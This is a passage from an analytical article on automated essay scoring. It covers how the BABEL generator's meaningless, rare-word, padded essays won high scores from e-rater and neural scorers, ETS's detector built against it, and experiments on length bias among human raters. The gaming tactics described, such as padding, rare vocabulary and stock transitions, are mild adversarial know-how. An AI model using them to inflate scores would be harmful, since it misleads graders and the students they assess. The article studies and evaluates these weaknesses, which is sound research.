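A length-only rule would therefore reach about 0.70 on average, or somewhat less after rounding to whole scores. The median commercial engine reached 0.74. The two figures come from different portions of the ASAP essays, but the small gap affects how to interpret the headline result, because the software that matched human raters also did only slightly better than a word count.

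It doesn't follow that the engines were counting words. If an engine correlates with human scores at *a*, and length correlates with them at *b*, the engine's own correlation with length must lie between these limits:

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

The median engine's correlation with the resolved scores averaged 0.75. If length correlated with those scores at *b* = 0.70, the engine's correlation with length could be anything from 0.05 to almost 1. An engine that ignored length could therefore agree with the raters as closely as one that measured almost nothing else. Even if the engine's correlation with the scores rose to *a* = 0.90, the range would only narrow to between 0.32 and 0.94.

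Reporting a length-only baseline would have shown readers how little they could conclude from the agreement. To find out what the engines were doing, researchers also need the correlation between each engine's scores and word count, and the variance the engine explains beyond length, which Chodorow and Burstein had calculated for e-rater in 2004. Shermis's team later released the raw test scores of seven of the nine engines, so researchers can do these calculations for those seven. The other two vendors did not want their data made public, even anonymously.

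## The BABEL generator and the detector built against it, 2012 to 2023

In April 2012, soon after Shermis and Hamner released their comparison, The New York Times had Perelman try e-rater. ETS was the only company that let him test its software (Webley, 2012, *Think Computers Can Replace Humans as Test Graders?*). One prompt asked how far students' demands for luxuries such as private bathrooms are to blame for the rising cost of college. Perelman blamed greedy teaching assistants, who he said "receive a plethora of extra benefits such as private jets". E-rater gave the essay a 6, the top score.

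The blog Bishop Blougram (2014) reproduces the beginning of the essay, which states that college is "ambiguous" and that without it most of the world's learning "would be egregious". Perelman chose such words on purpose. Collier (2012) reports that Perelman tried 17 essays on e-rater and got higher scores when he used words like "egregious" and "plethora", even incorrectly. E-rater also gave him credit for random, unconnected chunks of text he had copied into an essay. Webley reports that it gave higher scores to long essays, long paragraphs and long sentences.

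The private jets are the best-known part of this test, but they are weak evidence against e-rater, which could not check facts. Nitin Madnani, an ETS researcher, later said that human readers, who may have two minutes per essay, would not check such details either. Even so, human readers would probably notice the jets. The test's larger problem is that Perelman was an expert who knew what the program rewarded, and he later called this early work "unsystematic". Defenders of automated scoring replied that experts could fool the software but students could not.

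### How BABEL builds an essay

To answer them, Perelman decided to attack the software with another computer, which would be less intelligent than any student. In 2014 he and three students from MIT and Harvard, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, wrote the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. Beckman had surveyed his friends' SAT essays four years earlier. Perelman explains in *BABEL Generator* that if scoring programs consistently gave high scores to gibberish, they could not be measuring anything essential to human communication.

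A user types in up to three keywords from the prompt, and BABEL returns an essay of about 500 words. The team has not described the program in detail, but Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, say that it is based on the Dada Engine, which generates random text from a grammar. A grammar in this sense is a set of sentence patterns with slots, plus lists of words that can fill each slot. The patterns are easy to see in the openings of three essays, one of them from Curmudgucation's *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*:

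| Keywords | First words of the essay |
|---|---|
| privacy | "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded" |
| snow, holidays | "Vacation has not, and in all likelihood never will be trite" |
| isolationism, Europe, war | "Warfare has not, and no doubt never will be expedited" |

The program replaces a keyword with a related word, puts it into a fixed pattern and fills the other slots at random. In two of the three essays, the next sentence is a claim about what humankind "will always" do to the keyword.

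Such text suits the e-rater features described earlier. Its few spelling and grammar mistakes keep the error rates low. Its paragraphs and transition phrases look like organization and development, and its long, rare words score well on both vocabulary features. The keywords make it look relevant to the prompt. BABEL does make some grammar mistakes, such as leaving out "been" in "has not, and never will be", but they evidently did little harm to its scores.

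### The scores

The first published result came from MY Access!, a classroom version of Vantage Learning's IntelliMetric. Curmudgucation's *Computer Writer Vs. Computer Grader* (2014) reports that the essay on privacy scored 5.4 out of 6, with strong marks for "focus and meaning". Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* notes that the same scoring technology served as the GMAT's second reader. But the result covered only one essay, and Popular Science noted at the time that it was unclear whether Perelman had tested BABEL systematically.

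He did so on ScoreItNow, a GRE practice site that uses e-rater to score essays. Perelman says ETS would no longer give him direct access unless he signed an agreement letting it review anything he published about the results. He got scores for 38 BABEL essays: 16 received a 6, 18 a 5 and four a 4, for an average of 5.3. Pearson had refused to let him try its engine.

Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, ran BABEL essays through four neural systems and the edX engine, an open-source program that came third in the public ASAP competition. They used all eight ASAP prompts, which have different scoring scales, so the table below shows each average score as a position between the lowest and highest possible scores.

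| Scoring system | BABEL essays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IntelliMetric, in MY Access! | 1 | 5.4 out of 6 |
| e-rater, on the GRE practice site | 38 | Average 5.3 out of 6 |
| e-rater, 2014 version, tested by ETS | More than 100,000 | Mostly 4 or 5 out of 6 |
| edX engine | Not stated | 65% of the way up the scale |
| Four neural systems | Not stated | 34%, 45%, 81% and 92% of the way up the scale |

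Kabra and colleagues say that almost all the systems gave these essays at least 60% of the available range, but their figures support that for three of the five. The other two still scored the essays far above the zero that Kabra and colleagues think they deserved.

A single BABEL essay can be a misleading example. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) includes one that scored 22 out of 30 from a neural system called SkipFlow, but Kabra and colleagues report an average of only 12.1 for SkipFlow on the same prompt.

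### Longer nonsense

For an article in *The Journal of Writing Assessment* in 2020, Perelman made longer essays out of short ones. Curmudgucation's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays* explains that he generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their sentences together. Most of the 38 essays in his table run to well over 900 words, about twice what BABEL normally produces, so they presumably came from such mergers. Here are the scores grouped by length:

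| Words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–673 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 788–896 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 910–998 | 26 | 0 | 11 | 15 |

On four topics, Perelman submitted both short and long essays. The short ones averaged 4.0 to 4.5, depending on the topic, and those of more than 850 words averaged 5.3 to 5.8, so doubling the amount of nonsense went with a gain of a little over one point. The comparison is inexact because the table does not show which short essays were combined to make which long ones.

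Across all 38 essays, the correlation between word count and score is 0.74. This means more than the similar correlations for students' essays, because BABEL essays are all equally meaningless, so better writing cannot explain it. But the correlation depends heavily on the seven short essays and is 0.44 without them.

(One essay had 1,071 words and received no score, because it exceeded the limit that ETS had set for e-rater. Nine others have between 990 and 998 words. A published length limit catches the careless, but it also tells everyone else how much they can write.)

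#### Length, rare words and paragraphs

Rare words cannot explain the difference between the short and long essays, because merging two BABEL essays with similar vocabulary leaves e-rater's two vocabulary measures roughly unchanged.

Rare words may still help to explain why even the short essays reached a 4. Perelman did not test this by replacing them with ordinary words and scoring the essays again. In the nearest experiment, which Cahill and colleagues summarize, Bejar, Flor, Futagi and Ramineni (2014) replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the e-rater scores did not change. A few rare words thus do little for most essays' scores, but BABEL uses them in nearly every sentence.

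The neural systems responded differently. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) divided each essay's score among its words. In BABEL essays, words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered the score, while common words such as "celebration" raised it. Singla and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence for Perelman's claim about obscure vocabulary. That conclusion is fair for the systems they tested, which were trained on school essays, but it does not carry over to e-rater, which has features specifically for rare and long words.

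The number of paragraphs is harder to separate from length. Curmudgucation's summary of the 2020 article lists essay length, number of paragraphs and paragraph length as things that e-rater rewarded. Merging two essays changes the essay length and at least one of the two paragraph measures. The version of e-rater that Attali and Burstein described has no word-count feature, so extra words can raise the score only through other features, mainly organization, development and the error rates.

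Paragraphs may be one way that length affected e-rater's score, so length and paragraphs are not entirely separate explanations. Perelman's table gives only word counts and scores. An experimenter could learn more by submitting the same 980 words in five paragraphs and then in ten.

Kabra and colleagues come closer to isolating length, although for this they altered student essays instead of using BABEL. They inserted unsuitable text and either kept the essay at its original length or let it grow. When they inserted the text at the beginning, the share of essays whose scores rose was 12% higher on average if the essay could grow. The difference was 7% for insertions at the end, and there was none for insertions in the middle. The gains were about the same size either way.

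### The ETS detector

Cahill and Flor worked at ETS, and Chodorow had helped to develop e-rater. The three wanted to detect BABEL essays automatically without flagging genuine ones. They took 20 prompts from each of five writing tasks: two on a test for graduate school, one on a test for future teachers and two on a test of English proficiency. They generated at least 1,000 BABEL essays for each of the 100 prompts.

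The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or a 5. None triggered any of e-rater's existing flags, including those for repetition and off-topic writing. The 2016 version had three new features, including one for discourse coherence. It lowered many scores to 3 on three of the tasks but made little or no difference on the other two. These scores are lower than Perelman's, perhaps because ETS used the essays as BABEL produced them and he mostly used merged ones.

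Cahill and colleagues then chose about 97,000 real essays with a similar spread of e-rater scores. To see how the two groups reached the same scores, they compared the groups on each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{BABEL}}(x) - F_{\text{real}}(x) \right|$$

*F*(*x*) is the proportion of essays in a group with a value of *x* or less on the feature. *D* is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

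| Feature | *D*, lowest to highest of the five tasks |
|---|---|
| Rarity of the words | 1.00 |
| Overall grammaticality | 0.97–1.00 |
| Length of the words | 0.97–0.99 |
| Word combinations and prepositions | 0.93–0.99 |
| Grammar errors | 0.75–0.93 |
| Organization | 0.39–0.77 |
| Development | 0.26–0.77 |
| Discourse coherence | 0.22–0.88 |
| Mechanics, such as spelling | 0.21–0.37 |

BABEL's vocabulary was so extreme that its essays' values on the vocabulary feature did not overlap with those of the real essays on any task. The grammaticality feature separated the two groups almost as well because it depends on how often words occur together in ordinary English. The coherence feature separated them poorly on some tasks, even though coherence is what the BABEL essays most obviously lack. That feature relies on transition words and chains of related vocabulary, and BABEL supplies plenty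 of transition words.

E-rater could not use these differences because it adds up the features and does not check whether their combination is plausible. Cahill and colleagues therefore trained a separate program on the same features. The program was a random forest, a collection of many decision trees that each sort essays by a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. The forest's answer is the one that most trees give.

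They trained the detector on 80% of the essays and tested it on the rest. It identified all 21,851 BABEL essays and flagged none of the 19,409 real ones. Since they divided the essays at random, the test essays came from the same generator and the same prompts as the training essays. The result does not show how well the detector would do against a different generator.

In a broader check for false alarms, Cahill and colleagues ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real tests, covering 581 prompts. It flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. (The figure of 76 in their abstract is for one of the five tasks.) Human raters had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable or given them a 0. They had given another 31 a score of 1 and the remaining essay a score of 2. A flagged essay goes to another human rater, so a false alarm does the test-taker very little harm.

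One of the flagged essays doesn't look like BABEL output. It has many spelling mistakes and contains phrases such as "do not fill in as takes after", which may be "do not work as follows" with synonyms swapped in. If so, the detector flagged a student's attempt to disguise memorized or copied text, which is a more realistic trick than submitting computer-generated nonsense. Cahill and colleagues say only that the essay uses some rare and long words, not entirely correctly.

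Other groups have also found BABEL essays easy to detect. Singla and colleagues used a language model to measure how predictable each essay's text was, and flagged the unusually unpredictable ones. This caught every BABEL essay on the three prompts they report. It also flagged just under 1% of normal essays on two of those prompts, a rate that would produce more than 3,000 false alarms in a collection the size of ETS's. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) uses a different method to separate BABEL essays from real ones.

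ETS said in 2018 that it was adding the detector to e-rater. On December 26, 2023, it received US patent 11,854,432, *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023). The patent covers the general procedure of comparing nonsensical and genuine essays feature by feature and building a classifier from the differences.

### What the detector leaves in place

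Perelman objects that no student can use BABEL in an exam, so detecting BABEL essays protects the test against something that would never happen. The weakness that BABEL exposed is still there. In KQED's *More States Opting to Robo-Grade Student Essays by Computer* (2018), he said that students would not bring the generator to a test but would learn its tricks, such as big words, complex sentences and stock phrases. Curmudgucation more harshly accuses ETS of trying to catch its critics instead of improving its scoring.

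ETS's own results support much of this. The detector withholds scores from essays that look like BABEL's, but it does not make e-rater better at judging whether an essay makes sense. It also seems to depend largely on strange vocabulary. Cahill and colleagues point out that "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" would be no more coherent with "rowdy" and "greed" in place of the rare words. An essay of incoherent sentences written in common words might well escape the detector, but they did not test one.

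They did not claim to have solved the wider problem. They describe BABEL as "just one kind of gaming strategy" and say that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to identify. They also tried a more general measure, which estimates how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. Each word gets a list of 300 numbers, learned from a huge collection of news articles, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. For an essay with *n* content words and lists *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>n</sub>, the measure is the average similarity of all pairs:

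$$\text{cohesion} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

The cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. BABEL essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096 on the five tasks, and real essays between 0.103 and 0.135. On four tasks the two groups barely overlapped. On the fifth, in which students summarize two sources, they overlapped considerably (*D* was 0.60), so a cut-off that caught most BABEL essays would also have flagged many real ones. This measure addresses Perelman's objection better than the detector does, because it tests for a fault that a human reader would also notice. But it could not detect padding that stays on topic, since a student who repeats a point uses closely related words.

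ETS's other defense, which Madnani gave to KQED, is that a person also reads every GRE essay, so pure babble would never pass. This is convincing for the GRE, because when e-rater and the first human rater disagree widely, ETS brings in another person and typically discards e-rater's score. The defense does not cover practice sites or tests scored only by software, where a detector has some practical value.

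Madnani also argued that a student who learns everything the software checks for and puts it into an essay is writing well. That may be true of a clear thesis or correct grammar, but it can't be true of everything that raises an e-rater score, because the BABEL essays were meaningless and still did well on its features, and longer ones did better.

But BABEL doesn't show how much a real test-taker could gain. Its essays combine correct sentences, rare words and great length to a degree few people could manage in an exam. To write 980 words in half an hour, a student would have to produce 33 words a minute, almost three times the average pace on the SAT essay. The 38 scores therefore show that e-rater could give a 6 to a meaningless essay, but not that a weak student could write one that would get a 6.

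Real test-takers hardly ever submit anything like BABEL's output, and the detector flagged only 90 of 434,656 essays. In a pilot study, Singla and colleagues paid 20 test-takers and three experts to try to fool a testing company's scoring system. Some of them did use BABEL-like nonsense, but they had been asked to cheat and had seen the researchers' own tests beforehand.

Students in real exams have used more ordinary tricks. In Utah, where software alone scored about 80% of essays, an official told KQED that some students had written one good paragraph and copied it four times to make a five-paragraph essay. Others had padded their essays with long quotations from the question or from the text they were supposed to analyze. One filled a page with the letter "b" and got a good score. Utah updated its software to spot each trick as it appeared.

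Most of these tricks depend on length, and a detector trained on BABEL's vocabulary was not trained to detect them. Among the 434,656 real essays, it flagged none that a human rater had given a 3 or more. This makes it safe to use, but it also means it would not help with a reasonable essay that a student has padded from 300 words to 500.

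## Is length a sign of quality or a bias in the rater?

Unlike BABEL's nonsense, longer essays by real students may really be better. Fleckenstein and colleagues set out two possible reasons why human scores rise with length:

- The appropriate heuristic assumption: a writer needs a certain number of words to develop a point of view, and writing a lot in half an hour takes fluency, so raters are right to treat length as a sign of quality.
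- The judgment bias assumption: some or all of the credit that raters give for length has nothing to do with how well the student writes.

If length is only a sign of quality, two equally good essays should get the same score even when one is longer, whereas a rater biased toward length would score the longer one higher. Both explanations can be partly true, since a rater can be right that longer essays tend to be better and still give them too much credit.

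Fleckenstein and colleagues think there is more reason to reward length when students write in a foreign language. These students have to search for words and grammar, which leaves them less attention for content, so writing at length is an achievement in itself. They see less reason to reward length in e-mails, which readers expect to be short.

### Why a correlation cannot decide

Measure quality, length and score in standard deviations, and suppose that a rater's score is *a* times quality, plus *b* times length, plus random error. If quality and length correlate at ρ, then

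$$r_{\text{score, length}} = a\rho + b$$

Here are two invented groups of raters:

| | Weight on quality (*a*) | Correlation of quality and length (ρ) | Weight on length (*b*) | Correlation of score and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair raters | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Biased raters | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Researchers can observe only the last column. To fill in the others they would need a measure of quality that doesn't come from raters, and nobody has one.

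The correlation between length and human scores doesn't prove bias on its own, though researchers still sometimes treat it as proof. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 on the ASAP 2.0 essays and attributes it to a "human tendency to conflate length with quality". The language model's scores in that comparison were less strongly correlated with length, but this doesn't prove human bias either, because a model that fails to detect well-developed arguments would also produce a weaker correlation.

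### Does length only reflect how good a student's English is?

Fleckenstein and colleagues ran a correlational study and an experiment. The correlational study used 2,389 essays in which 11th-grade students in Germany and Switzerland discussed whether a teacher's ability to relate well to students matters more than knowledge of the subject. Trained ETS raters scored the essays from 0 to 5. The average score was 3.35, and the average length was 311 words.

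The researchers had no separate measure of each essay's quality, so they measured the students' English instead. They combined each student's English grade, a reading test, a listening test and the student's opinion of their own writing into a single proficiency factor. If length only reflects good English, it should correlate strongly with proficiency and add little to a prediction of essay scores that already includes proficiency.

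Neither was the case. Length correlated with proficiency at only 0.36, and it added 24 percentage points to the variance that proficiency explained:

| Predictors of the score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Proficiency | 38% |
| Length | 40% |
| Proficiency and length | 62% |

All three predictions also include country, gender, cognitive ability and the time of the test. The regression coefficients imply that, among equally proficient students, an essay 100 words longer scored about 0.36 points higher.

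Fleckenstein and colleagues say that this could support the bias assumption, but the 24 points are not an estimate of bias. A student with excellent English may have little to say about teachers and write a thin essay that deserves a low score. The proficiency factor also didn't include tests of grammar, vocabulary or writing, and it reflected students' grades and opinions of themselves more than their test results. Effort may matter too. The instructions told students to use as much of the 30 minutes as possible, and those who stopped early probably wrote shorter, worse essays.

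The 24 points could also understate the bias. More proficient students write longer essays, so some of the variance credited to proficiency may come from raters rewarding length.

In a 2016 study of first-graders by Pohlmann-Rother, Schoreit and Kürzinger, cited by Fleckenstein and colleagues, length correlated at 0.62 with both the overall rating and the rating of meaning and communication, but at only 0.09 with grammar and spelling. If raters gave long texts a general bonus, the grammar and spelling ratings should have risen too, so this result favors the view that length reflects content. However, a rater who more or less counts spelling mistakes has little room to be influenced by a general impression. On TOEFL essays, Lee, Gentile and Kantor found that scores for different qualities did tend to rise together.

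### Long weak essays and short strong ones are rare

To prepare their experiment, Fleckenstein and colleagues took 1,308 of the essays on which two ETS raters had agreed exactly and divided them into three groups by length:

| Expert score | Short (up to 261 words) | Medium (262–318) | Long (319 or more) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 147 | 33 | 15 | 195 |
| 3 | 260 | 299 | 204 | 763 |
| 4 | 22 | 110 | 218 | 350 |
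| Total | 429 | 442 | 437 | 1,308 |

Only 15 essays were long and low-scoring, and 22 were short and high-scoring. If length and score had been unrelated, there would have been about 65 and 115, given the same totals. A rater who scored by length alone, giving short essays a 2, medium ones a 3 and long ones a 4, would match the actual score about half the time and miss by two points only on these 37 essays.

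A rater with a strong bias toward length would therefore rarely make a glaring mistake, and ordinary scoring data contain few essays that could expose the bias. But such essays may be more common than the table suggests. Experts who reward length would give some long, weak essays a 3, which would put them in the middle row. The sample also leaves out essays on which the two raters disagreed, and these may well include many of the unusual cases.

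Lin could separate length from quality more easily because language models wrote the answers. Three sets of answers all averaged around 230 characters but earned from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks. Student essays of the same length seldom vary that much in quality unless someone selects them to.

### The trainee teachers who preferred short essays

For the experiment, Fleckenstein and colleagues chose five essays from each of the nine combinations of score and length, 45 in all. They recruited 84 trainee teachers with no experience of rating such texts. Each trainee scored nine essays, one from each combination, using the same TOEFL rubric as the experts. The essays in each row below had the same expert score, so the researchers planned to treat any effect of length within a row as bias.

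| Expert score | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| Average | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

Length affected scores, but short essays unexpectedly averaged 0.41 points more than long ones. Most of this difference came from the weakest essays, where the gap was 0.84 points, compared with 0.19 in each of the other two groups.

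Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that the trainees undervalued length. Many foreign-language teachers think of writing as avoiding mistakes, and a longer text usually contains more of them. The trainees may also have underestimated how hard it is to write 350 words of English in half an hour.

#### The problem with matching on expert scores

The experiment has a serious flaw, which Fleckenstein and colleagues concede. They matched the essays on expert scores, but if the experts reward length, a long essay that got a 3 is worse than a short essay that got the same score.

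Suppose that experts add half a point for every 100 words above 290 and subtract half a point for every 100 words below it. Here are three invented essays:

| Words | Real quality | Experts' adjustment | Expert score | Score from a neutral rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 290 | 3.0 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 390 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The neutral rater ignores length completely but appears to punish it. In general, let *Q* be an essay's quality and *L* its length above or below average. If experts give *Q* + *eL* and trainees give *Q* + *tL*, then

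$$\text{trainee score} = \text{expert score} + (t - e)L$$

The experiment measures only *t* − *e*, the difference between the two groups. The trainees' preference for short essays shows that they gave length less credit than the experts did. The experts may have given it too much credit, the trainees may have given it too little, or both.

Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that beginners would be less biased than highly trained raters, so they conclude that the experts are at least partly right to give credit for length. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes much of what the experiment was supposed to test. Training improves agreement between raters, but raters can agree because they share a bias.

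The table gives their explanation some independent support. The gap between short and long essays is more than four times as large among the weakest essays, where a longer text probably has the most mistakes to notice. If experts added the same bonus at every score level and the trainees were neutral, the gap should be about equal in all three rows. But with only five essays in each combination, a few unusually bad long ones could also have produced this pattern.

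Random error in the expert scores can't explain the result. If experts don't reward length and longer essays really are better on average, then of two essays that both got a 3, the longer one is more likely to have deserved a slightly higher score. A neutral trainee should therefore have slightly preferred the long essays.

The mix of essays was also unnatural, since each trainee saw as many long weak ones as long average ones. *Context counts* (2025) found that both experienced teachers and student teachers give texts lower ratings when the achievement level of the group is higher. The mix could therefore have shifted the trainees' scores overall, but it is a less likely reason for their preference for short essays, because every trainee rated the same mix.

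### Experiments that change the length

Fleckenstein and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies of how length affects teachers' overall judgments, and in both, longer texts got higher grades. Birkel and Birkel (2002) compared long, medium and short texts with many or few spelling errors, and found that both length and errors affected the judgments. Osnes (1995) found effects of length and handwriting. Comparisons between texts of different lengths are hard to interpret because the longer texts may have more content, in which case they deserve the higher grade.

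#### Making the same words look longer

One way around this is to keep the words and change only how long the essay looks. *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay If Others Word Process Theirs?* (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992) found that the same essays scored higher in handwriting than in type, possibly because typed essays look shorter. *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays From a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues, 1993) explains that the same researchers then double-spaced the typed copies and warned raters that typing affects how long an essay seems. The gap shrank by about 25%, but because they made both changes at once, we can't tell which one helped.

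Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, tested the spacing without the warning. They had teachers score 172 essays in three formats, with no teacher seeing the same essay twice. These are the average scores out of 20:

| Grade | Handwritten | Typed, single-spaced | Typed, double-spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
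| 10 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 13.0 |

Double spacing, which made essays look longer, did not significantly change scores in any grade, and in grade 10 the double-spaced copies scored lower. The number of mistakes readers notice better explains the advantage of handwriting. In a set of 30 essays, readers marked an average of 8.2 spelling errors in the typed copies and 4.7 in the handwritten ones.

So raters don't seem to judge an essay by the space it fills, but they could still be influenced by how much they have read by the end.

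#### Making the weaker text longer

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality. Practicing lawyers compared the documents in pairs and preferred the better one, which was almost always longer, 66.9% of the time. The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker document so that it was longer than the better one by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons with the new versions.

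The share of comparisons won by the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length with a simple model, in which quality adds *Q* to an even chance and length first adds *L* and then, after the reversal, subtracts it:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070, so length accounts for about two thirds of the better document's original advantage. The split is very uncertain, because the remaining third, attributed to quality, has a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57%.

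The rewritten documents were longer, but some of the analysis the model added may have been useful to a lawyer, so the result isn't an estimate of bias. Yang and colleagues say their method can't separate length bias from real differences in quality. In the original comparisons, a larger gap in length did not make lawyers significantly more likely to choose the better document, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they rewarded every extra word.

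#### Adding words that say nothing

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, avoided this problem by comparing texts with padded versions of themselves. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference, and made a longer version of each by hand. They repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, turned headings into introductory sentences and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 researchers to rate one version of one review, without telling them that the experiment was about length.

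On a seven-point scale, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. The padded version had a 64% chance of getting the higher score from two randomly chosen evaluators, counting ties as half. It also scored higher on all four detailed criteria. The largest gain, 0.83 on a five-point scale, was for whether the review covered everything it should.

This is good evidence that educated readers can mistake padding for substance, even when they have explicit criteria. It is weaker evidence of how much trained essay raters do so. The evaluators were volunteers whose ratings had no consequences, and few students could nearly triple the length of an essay in an exam. A peer review also has required parts, so a rater may mistake a summary repeated under another heading for an answer to a question the reviewer skipped. An essay has fewer such parts, so padding is harder to disguise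 in this way.

### Experienced and novice raters

Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two comparisons, Barkaoui (2010) and Attali (2016), in which length correlated slightly more strongly with scores from experienced raters than with scores from novices. If rewarding length were a beginner's shortcut, the correlation should be weaker for experienced raters.

In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, Attali (2016) had people with little or no scoring experience score 20 training essays, with immediate feedback on the correct score. The 14 who were accurate enough then scored other essays. Their scores had much the same average, spread and reliability as those of 16 experts.

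Less reliable scoring is unlikely to fully explain why novices' scores were more weakly correlated with essay length in the 2016 study. Random error weakens correlations, but the two groups' scores were about equally reliable.

The trainee teachers also gave length less weight than ETS's raters did, which fits the same pattern. Raters may learn from experience with timed essays that fluent writers produce more, or they may pick up habits from their colleagues and training samples. In 2011 Bejar suggested training raters with essays of different lengths at every score level, which would at least keep them from learning from the samples that a 6 must be long.

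Training aimed at a specific bias may work better than general experience. Russell and Tao (2004), in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, showed four raters how the same essays look in handwriting and in type, including how long they seem and how visible the errors are. Raters without this training gave the handwritten versions 15.3 points out of 20 and the typed ones 14.0. The four trained raters gave the handwritten versions 15.1 and the typed ones 15.2. Nobody has shown that this approach would work for length, and trainers would first need to know how much credit for length is too much.

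### What padding the same essay would show

An experiment like that of Goldberg and colleagues, but with student essays and trained raters, would test bias more directly than matching essays on expert scores. The experts' own preference for length would not matter, because each essay would be compared only with another version of itself. Three altered versions would be useful:

| Version of a 300-word essay | If length is only a sign of quality | If raters also reward length itself |
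|---|---|---|
| Padded to 400 words with restatements | Same score or lower | May score higher |
| Expanded to 400 words with new evidence | Higher score | Higher score |
| Cut to 220 words without losing a point | Same score or higher | May score lower |

With the expanded version, researchers can measure how much raters value real development by comparing the gain from 100 useful words with the gain from 100 empty ones. Each rater should see only one version of an essay, mixed in with ordinary essays and under the usual time pressure. If scores for a version have a standard deviation of one point, researchers would need roughly 175 independent ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points.

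A higher score for the padded essay would be clear evidence of bias, because padding doesn't improve an essay. An unchanged score would be harder to interpret, because a rater might take off 0.2 points for repetition and unknowingly add 0.2 for length. The shortened version helps here, because cutting needless words should, if anything, improve an essay. If raters gave it a lower score, the most likely reason would be its shorter length.

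## Language models as essay graders, 2024 to 2026

Developers can fine-tune a language model to grade essays, which means training it further on essays that people have already scored. They can also give a model the rubric and an essay and ask for a score, which researchers call zero-shot scoring because the model gets no scored examples.

Fine-tuned and zero-shot scorers should differ in how they treat length. A fine-tuned scorer learns whatever helps it predict human scores. If longer essays have higher scores in the training data, it will learn to score longer essays higher, whether the raters were rewarding better arguments or just more words. A zero-shot model isn't trained on the raters' scores, and rubrics rarely mention length, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to treat length as the raters do. It could still favor long essays independently of the raters, as language models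 often favor long answers when they judge chatbots.

### What fine-tuned scorers learn from raters

In *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, Ormerod and Kehat describe the usual procedure for fine-tuning. They replace the last layer of a language model, which predicts words, with a layer that has one output for each possible score. Then they adjust the model until its outputs match the human scores as closely as possible.

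ASAP 2.0 is a collection of about 24,700 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, scored from 1 to 6. Six models fine-tuned on it agreed with the human scores at a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.784 to 0.798, compared with 0.745 between two human raters. One of the six, a Llama model, kept its word-predicting layer and was trained to write the score.

Ormerod and Kehat do not report how closely the models' scores followed essay length, but a rough estimate is possible. Human scores on ASAP 2.0 correlate with length at about 0.71, and the models' scores correlate with the human scores at roughly 0.79. If the models exaggerated the link with length as much as an ordinary regression that includes word count, their scores would correlate with length at 0.71/0.79, or about 0.90. A neural network may not behave like a regression, though, and the two correlations alone are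 consistent with any value from 0.13 to 0.99.

One of the six models, DeBERTa, could process only the first 512 tokens of an essay. A token is a word or part of a word, so the cutoff came no later than the 512th word and usually well before it. Yet DeBERTa's QWK was 0.790, almost the same as Longformer's 0.798, even though Longformer could process about 4,000 tokens. Ormerod and Kehat object to cutting essays off because a model can't assess an essay's organization without its ending.

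The cut-off also limits what a student can gain from padding. DeBERTa can distinguish a 150-word essay from a 350-word one, but words added after the cut-off can't change the score. Words added earlier may lower it by pushing the student's best material past the cut-off.

### Twenty-two models on the same essays

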